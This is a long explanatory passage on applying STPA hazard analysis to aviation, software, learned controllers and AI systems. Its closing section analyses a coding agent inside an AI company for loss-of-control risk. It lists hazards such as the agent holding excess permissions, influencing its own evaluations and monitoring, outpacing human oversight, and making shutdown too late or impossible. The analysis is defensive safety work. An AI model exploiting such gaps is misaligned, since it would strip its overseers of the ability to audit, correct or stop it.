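The FAA also used the engine system as an exercise in its own evaluation of STPA. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, ICAO and NASA. More than 80 per cent of participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They first chose the questions the evaluation should answer, then learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard assessments. Another team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the participants saw these only after finishing their analyses.

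Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked with the standard methods. In the final survey, all respondents said that STPA was stronger at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation. Van Houdt and Thomas report that 87 per cent of respondents said STPA should become part of safety assessment and nobody said it should not, while 75 per cent thought that it would.

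The participants also considered the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Asked whether STPA would catch the aircraft's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no and 25 per cent did not answer. The survey's percentages all fit a group of 16, which would mean 11 said yes, one said no and four did not answer. Some participants had missed part of the discussion of the accidents because it ran longer than planned.

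Newcomers to STPA often hear this result first, and it is easy to overstate. The participants already knew why the 737 MAX had crashed when they gave their opinion. Nobody tested whether a team without that knowledge would find the problem in the original design documents. The participants were also comparing a trained group's imagined use of STPA with a company's actual use of older methods under time and cost pressure. An STPA team at the manufacturer would have faced the same pressures and might have made the same assumptions about how pilots would react.

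Thomas and Van Houdt add that regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify weaknesses in the 737 MAX, in some cases before they had the investigators' findings. That would be better evidence than the survey, but Thomas and Van Houdt do not describe those analyses or what the analysts knew when they began.

The participants' success with systems already in service is more persuasive than their opinions, because they found the flaws without seeing the incident records. But they were compared with teams that had done the original assessments years earlier, for a different purpose. No second group spent the same number of hours re-examining the same systems with FTA or FMEA. The participants also probably expected to find something, because they were taking part in an exercise.

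The evaluation was not independent of STPA's developers either. Thomas co-wrote the report, and his co-author was one of its two FAA sponsors. They acknowledge that the project did not cover a full certification and that the agencies did not take official positions. They also say a successful STPA usually needs an experienced facilitator, a role that typically takes years of work on large projects to learn. A company without a facilitator should include the cost of hiring or training one when it compares methods.

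An appendix to the report lists about 60 published uses of STPA in aviation. Many describe hazards that standard methods had missed, and none describes a hazard that STPA missed. Most of the entries come from talks at STPA's own workshops, where a team is unlikely to present an analysis that found nothing new. The list shows how people have used STPA, but it isn't useful for estimating how often the method succeeds. In one entry, the defence company L3Harris reports finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. That figure is not a sound basis for a budget, because the Stuttgart students were slower with STPA, and Sulaman and Beer took about the same time as each other.

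### Google's use of STPA for software

Google did not invent STPA and bears the losses from its own outages, so its decision to keep using the method is some evidence in the method's favour. Its engineers report in their USENIX article that each analysis of a complex system takes engineer-weeks. They say they have found hundreds of scenarios this way and addressed them with quick fixes and planned redesign before they caused an outage.

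In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus attributes the savings to the method narrowing the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. An ordinary diagram of a large software system shows data moving between dozens of programs, but not which program controls which. A control structure at Google typically has 10 to 15 boxes. One had only four, and the analysts noticed at once that a controller was not getting the feedback it needed for its decisions.

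*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller example, an analysis of how a programme for training staff in generative AI was managed. Google's product teams were among the groups in the control structure. The analysis took about 50 hours of total effort over four months, with two facilitators and the programme's owner meeting for an hour roughly every week. The presenters call the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

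Google has found it harder to get other engineers to use the method. It began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40. Examples such as Mars Polar Lander interested the engineers, but they could not see how these applied to software, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. In a two-day course on control structures, participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop covered all four steps and filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Holthaus reports that most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. The company is now recording short lessons with templates, so engineers can begin an analysis as they learn and an expert can join later.

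None of this shows that STPA finds more than another method would. Neither article compares the number of outages before and after Google adopted it, or reports what a team found using an FMEA on the same system. Some of the hundreds of scenarios might never have caused an outage, but this can't be checked because the engineers fixed them. Google also has ties to the method's developers, and its staff taught the 2026 workshop with Thomas.

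Hindsight can also easily make a method look more effective than it is when it is applied to past software outages. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes an STPA, based on public information, of the Amazon system behind a costly outage, and concludes that the analysis would have revealed the problems in advance. But the blogger already knew that the system had failed and which part to study. Amazon's engineers would have had to choose that system from among many, then pick out the important scenario from a long list.

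### What a decisive trial would look like

A single trial could avoid most of these weaknesses. The organisers would collect the original design documents for perhaps ten systems, including some that later had accidents or serious incidents and some that ran for years without one, and keep the service records secret. The accidents should include some caused by worn-out parts as well as some caused by software errors and by misunderstandings between people and machines, so that the choice of cases does not favour one method.

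A controlled comparison would randomly assign professional teams with similar experience to the methods. Advocates of each method would train its teams, and all teams would get the same number of hours. One group should review the systems without any formal method. Another should use a single method twice, with different people each time, because any second look may find something new.

The teams would report their findings in plain language, without terms that reveal the method, such as "unsafe control action" or "failure mode". Judges with no ties to any method would merge duplicates and decide which findings were real, using tests where possible. They would use a rule written in advance to decide whether a finding matches a real event. The results should include how many of the known events each team found, how many of its other findings were real, how serious they were, and what the analysis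 cost.

Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose that STPA teams would find a particular flaw 80 per cent of the time and FMEA teams 40 per cent of the time. The organisers would need about 23 teams for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The Stuttgart experiment had three teams in total. Fewer than 23 per method would be enough if every team analysed several systems.

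A company can run a smaller comparison itself. It could choose a system whose incident history its analysts do not know, give two teams the same documents, and ask one to use STPA and the other to use the company's current method. This would show what each method costs the company and whether its staff find different problems with each, though one test would not settle how the methods compare in general.

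### When to use two methods

The evidence is good enough to recommend adding STPA to older methods for systems with a lot of software, several controllers or an important human role, but not to recommend dropping FMEA or FTA where physical parts matter. The eight hazards that Beer found only with FMEA are a small sample, but they included the hazard with the highest risk score.

Using two methods makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences and the system combines hardware that wears out with software or people that make decisions. A team might use STPA early, while it can still change the design, and add an FMEA once it has chosen the parts. If a regulator wants a probability, the team will also need a fault tree, because STPA does not produce probabilities. The nuclear industry's Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS) procedure combines STPA with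 fault trees.

Combining STPA's results with those of other methods takes work. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a project at the helicopter maker Bell, which used STPA alongside the standard civil and military methods for an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The team planned to add the STPA findings to its existing analyses, but found that methods such as FHA could not represent some of the unsafe behaviour, even after the team knew about it. A project that uses both STPA and the standard methods should therefore keep a common list of hazards and constraints outside either method's forms.

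One method is often enough for a simpler system or a smaller budget. An FMEA of physical parts would add little to an STPA of a cloud service with no hardware of its own. For a simple pump with a well-known record of failures, an FMEA may find most of the important hazards and cost less than training a team in STPA.

If a team does do a second analysis, different people should carry it out, without seeing the first. Some of the extra hazards in the collision avoidance study may have come from having a second analyst rather than a second method. Separate lists also let the team use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both analyses missed. If two lists of 20 hazards each have 16 in common, the estimated total is about 25, of which the team has found 24. If they have only 5 in common, the estimate is 80, and the team has found 35.

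## Analysing a system with a learned component

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. If the learned component is a controller, such as a neural network that flies an aircraft, most of STPA stays the same. The losses and hazards don't depend on how the controller works, and a command that is unsafe in some context is unsafe whether it comes from a programmer's rule or from a network. The difficulty comes in step 4, when the analyst has to explain why the controller would give an unsafe command.

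In the teaching example of the aborted landing, the cause was a written rule that ignored fuel, and engineers could read and change it. A neural network has no written rule. It computes commands from its inputs using a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the results are good, so nobody can pick out the numbers that stand for "abort if the crosswind is too strong".

An analyst can't read the network's process model directly either. A conventional controller stores its estimate of the crosswind in a variable that engineers can display. A network may spread this estimate across many internal values, or it may have no estimate and instead respond to something that usually accompanied a crosswind in training. Testers can measure which conditions go together with unsafe commands, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *RL-STPA* that this gives only a limited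 understanding of what causes a network's decisions.

The network's behaviour can also change after the analysis. Engineers who retrain a network to land better in rain may also change how it lands in dry weather, without editing any code. Even without retraining, a network that performs well in simulation may behave differently where the real environment differs from the simulated one.

Analysts have three main options. They can treat the network as a black box that might issue any command, divide it into a part that perceives and a part that decides, or draw a second control structure for the people and tools that train it. A team can combine them to find more kinds of problems, but each adds work.

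### The XQ-58A as a black box

In July 2023, the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks. Engineers had trained these networks, called agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. The agents controlled the aircraft's roll rate, its throttle and the force of its turns and climbs. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes.

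Bowers and Thomas describe three sessions in which the test team applied STPA before the flight. The team spent four days on training and an analysis of the aircraft alone, five days on further training and an analysis that included the agents, and two days adding detail about the agents. The team assumed that an agent could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it could handle that.

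The aircraft's flight computer clipped each of the agent's commands to a minimum and maximum, and switched the agent off if the aircraft exceeded set speed or altitude limits. The engineers had trained the agents to stay within limits, and an agent would disable itself if it exceeded them. The remote pilot could also switch the agent off at any time.

The team found that the command limiters were too simple. The limiters checked the size of each command separately, so they would allow two commands that were acceptable alone but unsafe together. They also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could roll the aircraft left and right in growing swings with every command inside the permitted range. Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres.

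The automatic cut-off had a different problem. The team could not easily change its speed and altitude limits, so the only way to test it in flight was to take the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, testers could have set the minimum altitude much higher for one flight and checked the cut-off there, with plenty of room to recover.

The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on without the agent being in control. A pilot who wrongly believed the agent was flying the aircraft might leave it alone. Bowers and Thomas recommend an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

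All three findings concern conventional software and displays, so engineers could fix them without understanding the network. The black-box assumption made the limiters' weakness harder to dismiss, because nobody could show that the agents would never command growing swings. Engineers might have shown this for a conventional autopilot from its code.

The aircraft's design was already fixed when the team analysed it, so they could deal with some problems only by changing the test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend using STPA during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis. They say STPA revealed new hazards and gaps, but do not compare it with another method.

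The black-box approach works best when something independent of the network can detect a dangerous command or its effects. An altimeter can show that an aircraft is too low, whatever the agent is doing. But if a car's camera network is the only source of information about a child in the road, a simple limiter cannot check whether "continue" is a safe command.

### A filter between the network and the aircraft

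Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a more capable safeguard. In their hypothetical flight test, a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with one flown by a human. Under an arrangement called run-time assurance, a separate program checks each of the network's commands and replaces any that would break a safety constraint. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time, and a monitor returns control to that pilot if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of speeds, angles and forces.

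The program is a filter that changes the network's command as little as possible. If the network asks for command u<sub>des</sub>, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

‖u<sub>des</sub> − u‖²

among the commands that satisfy every constraint. For collision avoidance, let h be the distance between the aircraft minus the minimum safe distance. The constraint is

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The aircraft may therefore approach quickly when they are far apart, but must approach more slowly as they get closer.

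Suppose the minimum distance is 50 metres and α(h) is 0.1h, in metres per second. At 250 metres apart, h is 200, so the aircraft may close at up to 20 metres per second. At 100 metres the limit is 5, and at 50 metres they may not close at all. If the network commands a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the filter allows it at 250 metres but reduces it to 5 at 100 metres. Limiters like those on the XQ-58A would treat the two commands alike. The example assumes that commands change the closing speed at once. For real aircraft, the constraint must also exclude states in which they are still far enough apart but can no longer slow down in time.

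Much of the analysis concerns the filter rather than the network. Hobbs and colleagues wrote five requirements for the signal from the network to the filter, and 16 for the signal the filter sends on. The requirements for the network include training it either with penalties for unsafe behaviour or with the filter running, and telling the pilot about any fault. For the filter, they considered what happens if no safe command exists, or if somebody turns the filter off in flight and back on when the aircraft are already too close. The filter has no information about the turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft, so the safety pilot has to watch for it.

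The analysis showed that the design needed extra signals, including one that shows the pilot the network's status and another that shows whose commands are controlling the aircraft. The XQ-58A team found that its remote pilot lacked this kind of information, but that design was already finished. Hobbs and colleagues could add the signals to a diagram because nobody had built their system yet.

The study assumes that flights take place by day, in good weather and away from other traffic, with a human pilot on board, which makes the problem easier than ordinary flying. Hobbs and colleagues require that the filter act "only when necessary", but they leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to later design. Until somebody sets those rates, testers cannot tell whether the filter meets the requirement.

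### Separating perception from decision

Some driving systems have one part that turns camera images into a list of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and a planner that uses the list to choose a path. If the control structure shows the two separately, the analyst regains something like a process model. The list is the planner's representation of the road, and engineers can compare it with the actual road. The analyst can ask what the planner would do if the list left out a pedestrian or arrived late. This works only if the designers built such a list, and a single network that turns images directly into steering commands has none.

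The division does not tell the analyst which conditions could cause a perception error. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in connection with ISO 21448, a driving automation standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a specification is incomplete or a part does not perform well enough, even if nothing has broken. It calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies.

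Ahlbrecht and colleagues use the example of an automated shuttle approaching a bus stop in snow. They match the standard's terms to those of STPA:

| On the road | ISO 21448 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The designers did not prepare the shuttle for covered kerbs | Functional insufficiency | Causal factor |
| Snow covers the kerb | Triggering condition | Causal factor |
| The shuttle leaves its lane and drives over the kerb | Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe control action |
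| A person is waiting at the stop | Scenario condition | Context |
| The shuttle comes too close to the person | Hazard | Hazard |
| The shuttle hits and injures the person | Harm | Loss |

Hazardous behaviour corresponds to an unsafe control action only for commands to the whole vehicle. A message from one program to another can be an unsafe control action without being a movement of the shuttle. "Harm" is also narrower than "loss", because the standard covers only injury and damage to health.

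Ahlbrecht and colleagues report other researchers' criticism that STPA gives too little guidance on perception. STPA can account for a condition such as snow, but it has no systematic way of listing the conditions a vehicle may meet. Ahlbrecht and colleagues therefore add two stages before the search for causes. Engineers first draw a graph that links conditions, such as road markings and the positions of pedestrians, to the manoeuvre the vehicle should make. They then apply keywords to each item in the graph, much as a HAZOP team does. For example, applying "not provided" to "valid bus stop" identifies a scenario in which a shuttle stops where there is no valid stop and a following car runs into it.

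In the STPA that follows, every loss scenario must include at least one triggering condition and one functional insufficiency. A scenario that lists only "poor perception" is therefore incomplete until the analyst says what the vehicle failed to perceive and under what conditions. The extra preparation takes work, and the keywords cover only the conditions that someone has put in the graph. The bus stop example is deliberately simplified, so it does not show whether the method would be manageable for a whole city.

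According to Ahlbrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 mentions STPA in an annex as a suitable method. ISO labels all four of the standard's annexes "informative", meaning they give guidance, not requirements. The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles and includes an STPA example of about five pages, also in an informative annex. Its other sections cover numerical safety targets and the approval of retrained models. A carmaker can therefore cite both documents to support using STPA, but an STPA alone would not show that the carmaker had met either.

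### Training as a second control structure

A diagram of the finished vehicle cannot show that the cause of a bad command lies in the training data. Yet most early analyses of learned components covered only the finished system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers published between 2015 and 2023 and found only two that also modelled development.

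The DeepSTPA method adds the stages of preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment to the control structure. In this part of the structure, the developers are the controllers and the model is the process they control. They choose the data, set the reward and release the model, and they get feedback from the evaluation results. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to using STPA for machine learning, similarly treats models, datasets and people as controllers or controlled processes.

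Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to a car's automatic emergency brakes that use a network trained by reinforcement learning. One entry in their analysis is "Incomplete reward function design". For instance, a developer might reward the network for avoiding collisions but forget a secondary goal, and the trained network would then brake badly. This finding is useful because it shows who can correct the problem before training.

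Other entries are less useful. Hyperparameters are the settings that govern training, and the entry "Wrong hyperparameter setting" is circular because it does not specify what makes a setting wrong. A better entry would be "The developers release the network when nobody has tested it on wet roads".

DeepSTPA also divides the network into layers. One entry at this level is a layer examining the image too coarsely and so extracting too little information. This is a design choice, not a command, and the entry omits the conditions under which it would be dangerous. For another problem in the network, Qi and colleagues recommend experience replay, in which training reuses stored past experience, but their description of the training stage already includes such a store. Dividing the network into layers therefore seems to add less than the diagram of development does.

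Qi and colleagues compared their DeepSTPA results with those of Sun and colleagues, who used ordinary STPA to study emergency brakes. They rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as doing so "partially", but give no counts. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more complex. They point out that the result is unsurprising, because a larger diagram contains more commands to examine.

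The main practical difficulty with diagramming development is that the analyst needs to talk to the developers and see their records, and a company that buys a finished model may be able to do neither. But of the three options, only a diagram of development shows retraining as a command that somebody gives. Suppose a team retrains a braking network on images of snowy roads, tests it in snow and releases it. If the team tested only the old version on dry roads, releasing the new one is an unsafe control action, even if both versions passed all their tests.

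### RL-STPA and the simulated drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues take a more experimental approach in RL-STPA, a version of STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that examining every possible command in every possible state would take too much computing, so they divide the mission into phases and test for unsafe behaviour in each one. They demonstrate the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest.

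The first step is the same as in ordinary STPA. The losses include injury, damage and a failed mission. The main hazard, H-1, is that the drone violates its minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles.

Next, analysts divide the mission into subtasks, which replace the control structure. They base the division on the mission's timing, expert knowledge and patterns in the network's activity. For the drone, the three subtasks were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

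The researchers trained a single network on the whole mission for 20 million time steps, then tested it on separate subtasks. They report results only for avoiding obstacles. In each run, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach the same distance on the other side.

They then listed unsafe control actions, treating "obstacle avoidance" as if it were a single command. The drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or turn too weakly.

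To find loss scenarios, they disturbed the simulation and looked for the conditions in which the drone failed. The full method includes sensor noise, delayed controls and fog, but the demonstration varied only the wind and the obstacles. With a single tree, the success rates over 20 runs at each wind speed were:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
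| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance commands that were too weak or too strong.

The last steps use these results to set operating limits and change the training. The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. To extend this range, they added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained drone performed.

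The evidence for the operating limit is weak. At 4.5 metres per second the drone failed once in 20 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone sometimes came closer than the minimum separation. The paper counts these runs as successes because the drone did not crash, but hazard H-1, as the paper defines it, occurred in them.

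Replacing the control structure also removes some of what makes STPA useful. With no operator or feedback in the diagram, the method could not have found a problem like the unclear "autonomy mode" on the XQ-58A. Dividing the mission into phases might hide dangers in the transitions between them. A drone that swerves around a tree may begin its descent fast and tilted, but a landing test that always starts from level flight would not cover that case.

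RL-STPA is better seen as a way to organise tests of a network than as a replacement for STPA. The study has no comparison group, and an engineer who tested the drone in wind without using STPA would probably have found the same weakness.

### How often the network gives an unsafe command

STPA can identify which commands would be unsafe in which contexts, but not how often a network will give them. This matters less for a written rule, which engineers can often correct so that it never gives a particular command in a particular context. For a network, they usually have to estimate a rate. If c stands for a context, the overall probability of failure is

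P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure given c)

where Σ means adding up the results for all contexts. STPA helps to supply the list of contexts. Their frequencies have to come from records of how people use the system, and the failure rate in each context has to come from tests.

Take the drone's results with one tree, and suppose that 80 per cent of its flights are in winds of 2.25 metres per second or less, 15 per cent at 4.5 and 5 per cent at 9. The estimated probability of failure is

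0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.03

Three-quarters of the failures would come from the windiest 5 per cent of flights. Grounding the drone in those winds would reduce the failure rate from 3 per cent of all flights to about 0.8 per cent of the remaining flights.

But the zero failure rate in this calculation comes from only 20 runs at each wind speed, and 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. If that were the true rate in light winds, the drone would fail on about 14 per cent of all flights.

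Some researchers combine STPA with a method that does estimate risk. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses STPA to find a self-driving car's unsafe control actions, then measures their risk with a form of the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment. The combined method still needs a source for the network's error rates.

Another response is to design the system so that its safety does not depend on the network's error rate. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe a learned system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. They maintain that models trained on data cannot achieve the low failure rates that safety functions require. Their system therefore only advises the operators, and a separate conventional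 system shuts down the fuelling if hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. They recommend STPA for designing such systems but do not present an STPA analysis.

An STPA could still examine the forecasts, because the operators act on them. Hydrogen can burn when it makes up 4 per cent of the air. When the system had to estimate the size of the leak itself, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points, in data with readings of up to 31 per cent. The errors may be smaller near the 4 per cent limit, but an analyst could write the entry "The operator does not start the ventilation when hydrogen is approaching the limit" and list a forecast that is too low as the cause. The automatic shutdown would still act at 4 per cent, but the operator would have lost the chance to keep the gas below that level.

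## Analysing the people and organisation around an AI system

When a learned component is in use, some people act on its output, others chose to install it, and managers and regulators set the rules for both groups. If an analyst draws the system boundary around all of them, the model becomes one controller among several, and the analyst also looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback among the people.

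In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) of Delft University of Technology argues for this wider boundary by applying seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. In his view, choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. For example, developers of software that predicts crime can adjust the model until its output passes a statistical fairness test. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers using the model will still make more arrests there, and the developers may then retrain the model on the records of those arrests. Anyone who treats those records as feedback about crime has a false process model, because the records show where the police have been active.

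Another example shows why managers belong in the diagram. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Most press coverage concentrated on the operator, whose role the US National Transportation Safety Board identified as the probable cause. But the board also criticised Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. An analysis limited to the car and its operator would have left out the managers who could have changed these things.

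Dobbe also applies the four conditions for control to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials could act on a family's benefits, but they relied on illegitimate inputs and had no model of what a false accusation does to a family and no safeguard against making one. Dobbe thinks analysts would naturally have found these hazards if they had modelled the effects on people. That is plausible, but he reached this view after the scandal, and nobody has tested it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responds from the same system safety standpoint to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI.

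### When a warning becomes a command

In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three AI systems. A Dutch hospital is developing a program that warns of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. The third case is text-to-image platforms, which film-makers use to sketch scenes for clients. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew three boundaries for each system, mostly around preparing the data, building the model and using it, producing nine control structures.

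The control structure for the sepsis program depends on whether the hospital requires physicians to act on its alarms. If physicians may ignore an alarm, the alarm is feedback, and they control the two main commands, ordering a blood test and prescribing treatment. If they must act on it, the alarm becomes a third command, and the program moves above the physician in the diagram. A false alarm is then an unsafe control action rather than misleading feedback, even though the software is the same. Habit could have the same effect as a requirement if physicians are too busy to question the program.

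The analysis of the data found a hazard that a test of the model could easily miss. Hospital records may contain entries that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, and a program trained on them could learn to recognise that suspicion. It would then score well on past records but give little early warning, because somebody is already worried about the baby by the time those entries appear. In another scenario, an audit finds the program acceptably accurate, but a physician misreads an alarm and makes the wrong diagnosis.

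In the insulin case, the researchers first analysed only the artificial pancreas and its patient, who issues no commands in the diagram. They listed 17 unsafe control actions, mainly ones that led to too much or too little insulin. When they widened the boundary to include caregivers and physicians, they also found that a caregiver might misread an alert or a physician might prescribe the device to an unsuitable patient.

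The analysis of the image platforms identified 47 unsafe control actions, many of them failures of coordination. For example, a team responsible for ethical and legal requirements tells the product team what to filter out of the training data. If the first team has too many requests to review, its requirements arrive late, and the product team goes ahead with old filter settings. No part of the system has failed, and each team may be working sensibly to its own deadline.

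Several of these findings depend on a broad list of losses that includes patients' privacy, artists' creativity and a physician's reputation as well as death and injury. STPA allows this, but stakeholders may disagree about which losses matter, and the analyst decides whom to ask. Dobbe warns that system safety methods can reinforce existing power relationships, and wants the people a system might harm to have a say in its design.

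### Who did the work and what was difficult

Rismani did most of the analysis herself, and her co-authors reviewed it. For the sepsis program, she relied mainly on a published paper and conversations with its developers. For the insulin program, she met regularly with two reinforcement learning researchers for several months in 2023. For the image platforms, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, then spent 10 to 12 hours on the STPA for each of the platforms' boundaries. That is a modest amount of time, but it excludes the interviews, and Rismani already knew the method.

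Some difficulties came from the AI systems themselves. Developers told the researchers that they could see and control little of what a model had learned, so drawing a tight boundary around the model did not help much. A boundary around "use" of an image platform was too vague, because people can use one for almost anything. The researchers therefore analysed a single use, in which a film-maker prepares a video for a client. Anyone analysing a general-purpose model also has to choose which uses to include, and the analysis will not cover the others.

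Other difficulties came from STPA itself. Its vocabulary is hard for people who build machine learning products, so the researchers wrote a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and tried it with graduate students and in workshops. Commands and feedback also describe some working relationships poorly. For example, physicians and developers who design a model together influence each other, but neither commands the other. Finally, a company has to give its staff time for the analysis, and the researchers doubt many will.

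Rismani's earlier paper *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers FMEA and STPA as tools for responsible machine learning. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied safety engineering methods to the development of image models. Practitioners the researchers consulted liked that STPA starts from harms and maps a complicated system. The researchers judged STPA more structured than FMEA for image models, and better at finding hazards that come from how a company organises its work.

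The case studies show that a trained analyst with good access can apply STPA to a machine learning product. They are weaker evidence that a product team could do so alone. Some of the entries would fail the handbook's rules. For example, "The physician does not understand or misunderstands the output" is listed as a hazard, but it is a cause and belongs in a loss scenario. The hazard would be a state such as a baby with sepsis going untreated, which could also happen if the alarm never sounded. According to the researchers, scenarios in which a system's capabilities change after retraining are unique to AI. Retraining is new, but Rasmussen had already described how working systems drift towards higher risk.

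### A coding agent inside an AI company

AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, often before anyone outside the company can use them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś analyse a coding agent (a model that writes and runs code with some independence) at a generic company of this kind. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They base the company on public documents and assume that it already restricts access to sensitive resources, monitors the agent, reviews its code and investigates incidents. They then ask which hazards remain with these safeguards in place.

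They list six losses, which are the loss of:

- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity in following ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- legal standing or compliance with regulations
- human control over the company's code or infrastructure

The list of losses does not include deaths. Carlucci and colleagues explain that the boundary of the analysis is the company, and that society is a separate stakeholder with its own losses. This keeps the analysis manageable, but harm to the public counts only through its effect on the company, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. A regulator would need to add losses to the list before using the result.

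The eight hazards are:

| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires. |
| H-2 | The company adds the agent's output to its systems without an effective independent check. |
| H-3 | Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person. |
| H-4 | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or independence. |
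| H-5 | The agent is working on a problem beyond those for which the company has validated it. |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than the people and tools overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene. |
| H-7 | The model under evaluation has influenced the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. |
| H-8 | The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version. |

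Each hazard has three constraints. For H-2, an independent check must come first. If it does not, the company must detect the unchecked output and stop it from spreading. If a loss has already occurred, the company must find everything that used the output and restore a safe state.

The control structure has three controllers above the company's code. A safety and security team can stop an instance (one running copy) of the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. A software engineer can also stop an instance, give it instructions by chat and change its permissions. The agent is the third controller because it writes code and runs commands. From these seven actions, Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions.

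The seven commands do not include approving a code change. The researchers merged code review into broader loops to keep the diagram simple, but H-2 is largely about approvals. An analyst working through this list would never ask what happens when a reviewer approves a change too early or without understanding it.

### The stop command that comes too late

One entry deals with the most obvious safeguard, which is to switch the agent off:

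- UCA-4.3a: The safety and security team stops the agent too late, after it has already produced dangerous or harmful output [H-4].

Carlucci and colleagues connect this entry to four general causes. The team may see the need to act but have to wait for the company's decision procedure. The warning may be delayed or lost on its way to the team. It may arrive on time but go unnoticed among routine reports. Or automated systems may already be using the harmful output, so that stopping the agent no longer stops the harm. In all four cases, everyone can decide correctly and the stop command can work as designed.

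The causes need different remedies. Giving the person on duty authority to stop the agent would help with the first cause but not with a lost warning. Holding the agent's output until somebody has checked it would help with the last cause. For H-6, the researchers propose slowing the agent down, or holding its output, until oversight can keep up. Public documents suggest a delay of about 30 minutes before human review. Whether that is short enough depends on how much the agent can do in the meantime.

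A late stop is a clear instance of H-6, but neither the text nor the table of unsafe control actions links the two, so an engineer starting from H-6 would not find the late stop. The four causes also leave out the part of the control loop between the team and the agent, where a command sent in time could take too long to arrive. Thomas's formal method has a class of scenario for this. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and another instance of it to merge them into 35 types, and the delayed command may have been lost in the merging.

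Carlucci and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone would not have found problems like these. This is reasonable because the delay is in the company's procedures. But they rejected fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA on theoretical grounds without trying them on the same case. A HAZOP team could have produced the same entry by applying the guide word "late" to the stop command.

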